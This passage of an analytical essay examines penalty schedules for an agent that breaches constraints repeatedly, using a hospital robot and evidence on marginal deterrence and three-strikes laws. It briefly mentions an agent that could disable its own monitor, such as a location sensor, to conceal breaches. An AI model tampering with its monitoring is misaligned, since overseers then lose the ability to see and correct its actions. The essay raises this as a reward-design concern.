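P(n) > g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ for every n from 1 to N.

A forced breach uses up one chance and incurs P(1). Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the gains from the remaining chances, again from the largest. The agent adds no voluntary breach if

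P(n + 1) − P(1) > h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ for every n from 1 to N − 1.

The thresholds for the delivery robot are special cases of these conditions. Raising P(1) makes full compliance easier to secure, but if the final total P(N) is fixed, it also leaves less penalty to deter further breaches after a forced one.

### Six chances under a cap of 40

Suppose the hospital robot makes six trips. Crossing the ward saves 12 minutes on one of them and 5 minutes on each of the others. If a spill forces the robot to cross, it does so on the first trip, when crossing saves 5 minutes. The total penalty can be at most 40.

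| Schedule | Charges, from the first breach to the sixth | Crossings if none is forced | Crossings if one is forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off | 40, then 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Equal | 6.67 each | 1 | 2 |
| Falling | 13, then 5.4 each | 0 | 2 |
| Rising | 1.9, 3.8, 5.7, 7.6, 9.5, 11.4 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest at the second breach | 7.5, 12.1, then 5.1 each | 1 | 1 |

Under the one-off charge of 40 minutes, six crossings would save only 37, so the robot stays out. Once it has been forced to cross, the other five crossings save 32 minutes and add no further charge. If every crossing instead adds 6.67 minutes, the charge is more than the 5 minutes saved on most trips but less than the 12 saved on one, so the robot crosses only on that trip and on any trip where it has no choice.

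The falling schedule prevents the first voluntary crossing because the charge of 13 is more than the gain of 12. But if a forced crossing has already used up that charge, the 12-minute crossing adds only 5.4 to the penalty, so the robot makes it and then stops crossing. Rising charges do badly here because they are low when the robot makes its most profitable crossing.

With a cap of 40, no schedule can both prevent crossings when the robot is free and limit it to one when it is forced to cross. To do both, P(1) must exceed 12, and the five later charges must together exceed the 32 minutes that the remaining crossings would save, so the total must exceed 44. Charges of 12.1 for each of the first two crossings and 5.1 for each of the other four would work, for a total of 44.6.

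If the designer wants as few crossings as possible, the best schedule under a cap of 40 depends on f, the probability of the spill. The expected number of crossings is 6f for the one-off charge, 1 + f for equal charges, 2f for falling charges, and 1 for the schedule that is highest at the second breach. Falling charges are best when f is below one half, and the schedule with the highest second charge is best when f is above one half.

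The falling schedule has little margin for error, though. If the five smaller savings are 5.5 minutes instead of 5, the robot still never crosses by choice, but after a forced crossing it crosses on every trip, as it does under the one-off charge. Equal charges still give one crossing when none is forced and two when one is.

A cap on the total penalty also becomes less effective in longer runs. With a cap of 40, at most seven charges can exceed 5, so if enough trips offer a 5-minute saving, some of the later crossings must be worthwhile.

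### Where a cap comes from

The learning method can limit how large the penalty gets. Designers often scale or clip rewards to a fixed range because very large values can make training unstable. If the total reward for a run has to fit in that range, all the penalties in the run share it. A limit on each step's reward is less restrictive, because the designer can apply the full penalty again at the next breach.

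The value of the task can also limit how large the total penalty should be. Suppose the robot can refuse a delivery round that is worth 40 to it after travel time. If it expects more than 40 in penalties, it will stay on its charger. The merchant that circled near its home until time ran out had a similar incentive. Keeping the total penalty below the value of the task keeps the deliveries worthwhile however many breaches occur.

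Without a cap, the designer can charge 12.1 for every crossing. The robot then never crosses by choice and stops after a forced crossing, and the largest possible penalty is 72.6. Making the charges rise or fall would not improve compliance further, so the only reason to vary them would be that some crossings do more harm than others.

### Marginal deterrence

Writers on criminal law met the same problem much earlier. Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that if two crimes of unequal harm carry the same punishment, nothing deters people from the worse one when it brings a greater gain. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham applied the point to the parts of a single offence. He considered a penalty that saturates at the fifth blow, so that a man receives the same punishment for ten blows as for five, and reasoned that five of the ten go unpunished.

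According to Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More*, George Stigler introduced the phrase *marginal deterrence* to economics in 1970, about 200 years after Beccaria. Stigler remarked that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. He was responding to Gary Becker's 1968 model, in which the state saves money on policing by catching few offenders and punishing each as severely as possible. If every offence carries the maximum penalty, the state can't punish a worse offence more severely.

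Steven Shavell's *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) examines when penalties should rise with harm. If general policing gives every offence the same chance of detection, penalties that rise with harm have an additional benefit, because they give people who are not deterred a reason to choose a less harmful act. If the authorities can set enforcement separately for each act, the best penalties are equal, because the chance of detection can rise with harm instead. A monitor that reads every state detects all breaches equally well, so Shavell's argument for raising penalties with harm applies to it.

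Mookherjee and Png added the costs of enforcement in 1994 and found that for minor acts, expected penalties should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. For more harmful acts, how fast penalties should rise depends on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. A designer can subtract a number from a reward with almost no effort, so this reason for charging less than the harm mostly doesn't apply.

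Legal economists usually study repeat offenders separately from marginal deterrence. A survey by Polinsky and Shavell (2008), *law, public enforcement of*, lists the two as different extensions of the basic theory. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* combines them and finds that pursuing both can produce an inconsistent policy. For example, if sentences are capped and a third offence of any kind carries nearly the maximum, courts can add little when that offence is a serious one.

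### Homicides after three-strikes laws

Between 1993 and 1995, 24 American states passed "three strikes and you're out" laws. Most required a life sentence, with no release for at least 25 years, after a third conviction for a serious violent crime. People who entered prison for murder in 1992 had an average sentence of 23.5 years, so a robber with two earlier convictions faced a penalty close to the one for murder.

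Marvell and Moody (2001), in *The Lethal Effects of Three-Strikes Laws*, tested whether some of these offenders would kill victims or witnesses to avoid capture. Even rare killings of this kind could detectably raise the homicide rate, because there were only about six murders for every thousand other violent crimes. One extra killing per thousand of those crimes would raise the rate by about 17 per cent.

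They compared homicide rates in all 50 states from 1970 to 1998, adjusting for age structure, employment, income, prison population and other factors. The laws were associated with 10–12 per cent more homicides in the short run and 23–29 per cent more in the long run, or about 3,300 additional deaths a year. Other violent crime rose by only 1 or 2 per cent, so a general rise in crime does not explain the result.

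Some of the increase may have begun before the laws. Homicide rates in the three-strikes states rose by 3.2 per cent between 1992 and 1993, compared with 0.9 per cent elsewhere. Marvell and Moody found that the gap grew much larger once the laws took effect, and their result held when they allowed for earlier trends in several ways. Their estimate also depends partly on New York, which had no three-strikes law and where homicides fell by 62 per cent from 1993 to 1998. Without New York, the short-run estimate drops to 7 or 8 per cent.

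The differences between states are a bigger problem for the witness-killing explanation. California had the harshest law and had sentenced 4,468 people under it by July 1998, while most other states had barely used theirs. Yet the estimated effect on homicides in California was close to zero. Marvell and Moody suggest that deterrence and longer imprisonment may have offset the extra killings in California, and that offenders in other states may have feared the law even though prosecutors seldom applied it. Both explanations are possible, but state homicide totals cannot confirm either.

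Later studies have supported the association. Sloan and colleagues compared 188 large cities in states with and without the laws and also found a link with higher homicide rates (UPI, 2002). Their study relied on many of the same changes in law, so it is only partly an independent test. In *A Tale of Two Studies*, Mechoulan, Pantano and Rosenthal (2025) repeated the state analysis with newer methods designed for laws that start at different times and have different effects in different places, and found Marvell and Moody's conclusion robust. This makes a statistical artefact less likely, but it doesn't show why the homicides happened.

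### Offenders with the same record in a different order

Iyengar (2007), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, studied individual offenders in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego. She compared people with the same offences in different orders, before and after California's three-strikes law of 1994. The order mattered because only certain "triggering" offences activated the law, but after one of them any felony counted as a strike. Burglary was a triggering offence and theft was not, so someone convicted of theft and then burglary had one strike, while someone convicted of burglary and then theft had two.

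California's three-strikes law reduced reoffending by about 20 per cent among people facing a second strike and 28 per cent among those facing a third. But among those facing a third strike who did reoffend, the share committing a violent crime rose by 9 percentage points. A second strike doubled the normal sentence, so worse crimes still carried longer terms. A third strike carried at least 25 years to life for any felony, which removed most of the difference between the sentences for violent and nonviolent crimes.

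The rise in the violent share does not prove that anyone switched to violence. Suppose 70 of 100 offenders would commit non-violent crimes and 30 violent ones, and a law deters 30 of the first group and 5 of the second. The violent share rises from 30 to 38 per cent even though nobody switched. Iyengar acknowledges that she cannot fully separate this composition effect from switching. She cites the rise in robbery and the fall in burglary as evidence of some switching, since the two crimes have a similar aim but robbery involves force. Both counted as triggering offences.

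She also found that murder became less common among these offenders. Premeditated murder could bring the death penalty, so they still risked a harsher punishment for it. The decline fits the theory of marginal deterrence, but it does not support the idea that Californian offenders killed more witnesses.

Iyengar estimates that deterrence prevented about 74,000 violent crimes a year, while the shift towards violence added 21,000. The law therefore reduced violence overall, even though it gave the remaining offenders less reason to limit it. A large one-off charge can likewise reduce the number of agents that commit a first breach but worsen the behaviour of those that still do.

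Researchers disagree about how strongly three-strikes laws deterred crime. Marvell and Moody found almost no reduction in other crimes across the states. Helland and Tabarrok, in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, found that felony arrests in California fell by 17–20 per cent among people with two strikes. They compared people convicted of a strike offence with people tried for one but convicted of something lesser. Iyengar objects that the two groups may differ in other ways, and that the law may have changed who was convicted. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, reviewed sentencing research more widely and concluded that the prospect of prison deters people "not much" at current levels of punishment.

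### Where the analogy with a designed agent fails

A criminal who kills a witness hopes to escape the penalty for the first crime. Bansal and Troiano (2025), in *Justice at What Cost?*, give a condition for when this pays:

F(p₁ − p₀) > qM

Here F is the penalty for the first crime, p₁ and p₀ are the chances of being convicted of it if the witness is alive or dead, and q and M are the chance of conviction and the penalty for murder. Suppose that killing the witness reduces the chance of conviction for the first crime from 0.6 to 0.2, and that a murderer has a 0.5 chance of serving 30 years. If F is 20 years, killing the witness takes 8 years off the expected sentence for the first crime but adds 15 for the murder, so the criminal is better off leaving the witness alive. If F is 40 years, it takes off 16 years and still adds only 15, so the criminal is better off killing the witness.

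In this model, raising the penalty for the first crime strengthens the motive for the second. A one-off penalty does not have this effect, because the agent cannot escape it after the first breach. The homicide studies are therefore at least as much about concealment as about unpenalised second offences. They apply more closely to an agent that can interfere with its own monitor, such as a robot that switches off its location sensor.

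Bansal and Troiano tested the idea on laws that increased the penalties for sexual offences. They estimate that ending the exemption for rape within marriage led to 27 per cent more killings of wives, and that 25-year minimum sentences for abusing children led to 80 per cent more killings of children. The second estimate implies that the new sentences caused about 44 per cent of all child homicides in those states. This is a working paper, and an effect that large needs independent confirmation.

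People also respond to penalties differently from planners. An offender may not know the law, doubt that anyone will apply it, or give little weight to a sentence that starts years later. A planner works from the exact numbers in its metric, so a penalty that barely deters people may still deter a planner. Prison also keeps people from offending while they are inside, whereas a penalized robot carries on with its next delivery. The three-strikes studies show that flat penalties can matter outside a model, but the case for charging a designed agent for later breaches depends on the arithmetic of its objective.

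### When a one-off charge is right

Sometimes the first breach does all the harm. Once an agent has published a password, for example, publishing it again on the same page does no further damage. Penalizing the second publication would only make the agent give up something useful to avoid a harmless act.

When the total penalty is capped, charging all of it for the first breach is also the strongest way to deter a single tempting breach. With a cap of 40 and six chances to breach, a one-off charge can deter one breach worth 39 to the agent, as long as the other chances are worth almost nothing. Splitting the 40 into six equal charges can deter only a breach worth less than 6.67.

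Suppose the hospital robot has to stay out of a sterile room instead of a ward. The first entry each day contaminates the room, doing harm worth 40 minutes, and later entries do no further harm. With the same six chances as before, a robot charged only for its first entry stays out if it is free to do so, but enters all six times if one entry is forced. Both results are right, because after a forced entry the other five save 32 minutes and do no further harm. An equal charge of 6.67 minutes for every entry would let the robot contaminate the room to save 12 minutes.

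A one-off charge is suitable only when the constraint covers a single harm that the first breach does in full. A rule against disclosing any patient's record may cover a thousand records, and the first disclosure leaves 999 of them secret. A one-off charge therefore suits each record but not the rule as a whole.

### Matching the charge to the harm

Let H(n) be the total harm from n breaches, in the same units as the agent's other costs. The marginal penalty should then follow the marginal harm:

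P(n) − P(n − 1) = H(n) − H(n − 1)

The agent minimises its other costs plus P(n), the penalty for n breaches, while the designer wants to minimise those costs plus H(n), the harm the breaches do to others. If the two functions are equal, the agent and the designer rank every plan in the same order, whether or not a breach was forced. The agent then commits another breach only when its gain exceeds the added harm to everyone else.

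This rule does not always minimise the number of breaches. If each crossing of the ward does harm worth 8 minutes, the crossing that saves 12 minutes is worth making and those that save 5 are not. Equal charges of 6.67 produce that behaviour, although the falling schedule leads to fewer crossings when none is forced. If a monitor misses half of the crossings at random, the designer has to double the charge to 16 to keep the expected penalty at 8.

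Marginal harm can also fall or rise with each breach. The first person to read a confidential letter may do more damage than the tenth, so the charge should fall with each further reader. A patient may sleep through one noisy crossing and recover from a second, but become ill after a week of them, so the charge should rise as the crossings continue.

A designer will rarely know these amounts exactly, but small errors do little damage. If the charge for a breach differs from its harm by e, the robot makes the wrong choice only when its gain from the breach lies between the two, so each wrong choice loses at most e. When later breaches each do the same harm, charging too little for them is never worse than charging nothing. With a harm of 8 and a charge of 4, the robot still makes some bad crossings, but it would make all of those and more with a charge of 0. If the charge is too high, the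 robot will take long detours to avoid trivial harm.

Allowing for the circumstances of each breach is harder. The designer has to express lost sleep, lost privacy or physical danger in minutes of travel, often before anyone has seen the consequences. The number of earlier breaches may also be a poor guide to the harm of the next one. The robot's sixth crossing may disturb nobody at noon, while a second crossing at three in the morning may wake a patient who has just fallen asleep again after the first. No schedule based only on n can set the right penalty for both. The penalty would also have to depend on the time of day, how recently the robot last crossed and whether anyone was asleep, all of which the robot would need to be able to observe.
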